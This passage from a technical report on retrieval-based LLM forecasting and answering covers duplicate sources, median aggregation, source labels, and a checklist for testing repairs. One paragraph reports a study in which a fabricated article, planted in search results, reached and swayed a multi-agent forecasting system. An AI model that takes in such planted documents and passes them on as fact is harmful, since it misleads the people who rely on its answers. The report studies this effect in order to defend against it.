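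This protection fails when most of the documents repeat one story. Suppose the 0.70 comes from a wire story, and two more copies of it replace two of the other documents. The forecasts might then be 0.20, 0.25, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, with a median of 0.70. Grouping the copies first leaves 0.20, 0.25 and 0.70, and the median is 0.25 again.

Some evidence supports using the median. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in human forecasting tournaments, and making separate forecasts and taking their median also improved Lu and Zhang's small forecaster. However, this method requires a model call for every document, and it fails when documents matter only in combination. For example, one article might report that a minister will resign if an inquiry finds fault, and another that the inquiry has found fault. Neither article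 alone would justify a high forecast that the minister will resign.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents with the same model or document collection may supply much less independent information than their number suggests. More searches can also let in more bad documents. Zhang and Stadie found that a fabricated article reached at least one agent in 88% of runs of a multi-agent forecasting system, compared with 17% for a single search. Combining forecasts weakened the article's effect once it was in the context. The system reversed 54% of the forecasts that disagreed with the article, compared with 80% for the single search.

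Instructions are the easiest repair to make at this step, but they are often weak. Yang and colleagues' prompt alone reduced the slant by 0.019 to 0.130, compared with 0.186 to 0.287 for the quota. Telling models to ignore outlet names did little to remove their source preferences. Metales and colleagues gave phi4 a note that three reports were reprints of one story, but it still accepted 82% of false claims about invented people, compared with 90% without the note.

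### Source labels, logs and stated uncertainty

A list of five links can look like five confirmations. A label such as "five articles, three of them from one agency story" gives readers a better idea of how much evidence there is.

In Metales and colleagues' tests, labels of this kind affected some models too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims when it saw three reprints, and none when the reprints carried a note that they came from one source. With the note, it also rejected the true claims, even though it had accepted 64% of false claims from a single unlabeled report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, not as information about the number of sources.

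People may react differently. Shao and colleagues cite studies in which people also treated related reports as independent, so this kind of label could help readers. But the users in Yang's 2025 data didn't clearly prefer answers that cited better outlets. Neither finding tests the label itself. A builder can test it by showing it to a random half of users and asking everyone how likely the claim is. If the two groups give the same estimates when all the links lead back to one story, the label isn't working.

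Logs of searches and discarded documents are more useful to auditors, who need them for ablations, than to readers. The logs should include the text the model received, because web pages change. Few readers are likely to look through hundreds of rejected pages, and people often draw no conclusion from missing information. A sentence in the answer such as "the search found no figures on inflation" is probably easier for readers to use.

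The system can also tell readers how much its answer depends on which documents it selects. If four reasonable selections lead to estimates of 12%, 18%, 25% and 31%, the system could report "about 22%, or 12% to 31% depending on the sources". The range will be too narrow if all four selections lack the same evidence, and the extra runs cost money.

The range belongs beside the estimate. Moving a sound estimate towards 50% would only make its expected Brier score worse.

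### The acceptance checklist

For every repair, a builder should report how much it reduced slant, how much content it removed, and how it affected accuracy. Otherwise, a repair that mostly shortens answers can look like a success.

The runs with and without the repair should use the same questions, model version and saved search results. Running the unrepaired system twice shows how much its answers vary by chance. If the whole pool fits in the context, the answer the model gives after reading all of it, with copies grouped, is a good reference for factual questions.

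The builder should set the largest acceptable loss before running the tests, then check whether the 95% interval rules out a larger one. In Yang and colleagues' test with no added documents, the rating for how well the sources supported the answer changed by −0.019 points, with an interval from −0.133 to 0.090. This result would pass with a limit of 0.15 points, but with a limit of 0.10 the builder would need to test more questions, even though the measured change was small.

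The numerical limits in this checklist are starting points, and a medical or financial system may need stricter ones.

| Test | Comparison run | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Add queries for base rates and other views | Change in the model's estimate | Larger than the variation between identical runs |
| Copies | Add three reprints of an article already in the context | Change in the model's estimate | Larger than the variation between identical runs |
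| Wrong merges | Have people check 100 merged pairs without seeing the scores | Share of pairs that contain independent evidence | More than 5% |
| Stance labels | Have people label the selected documents | Share of contexts that really meet the quota | Less than 90% |
| Slant | Repair on and off, with even and lopsided pools | Distance from the full-pool answer, or from an even split on questions of value | No smaller with the repair, or an equally large slant the other way |
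| Lost content | Repair on and off | Neutral-fact coverage, with answer length and refusals | Interval allows a fall in coverage of more than 3 percentage points, or refusals rise |
| Accuracy | Repair on and off, on questions with known outcomes | Share of correct answers, or Brier score and AUC | Interval allows a loss above the preset limit |
| Disclosure | Show it to a random half of readers | Distance of readers' estimates from the full-pool answer | No smaller with the disclosure |
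| Running cost | Repair on and off | Time and model calls per answer | Above the budget |
| Change of model | Repeat the slant, content and accuracy tests | The same measures | Any result that no longer passes |
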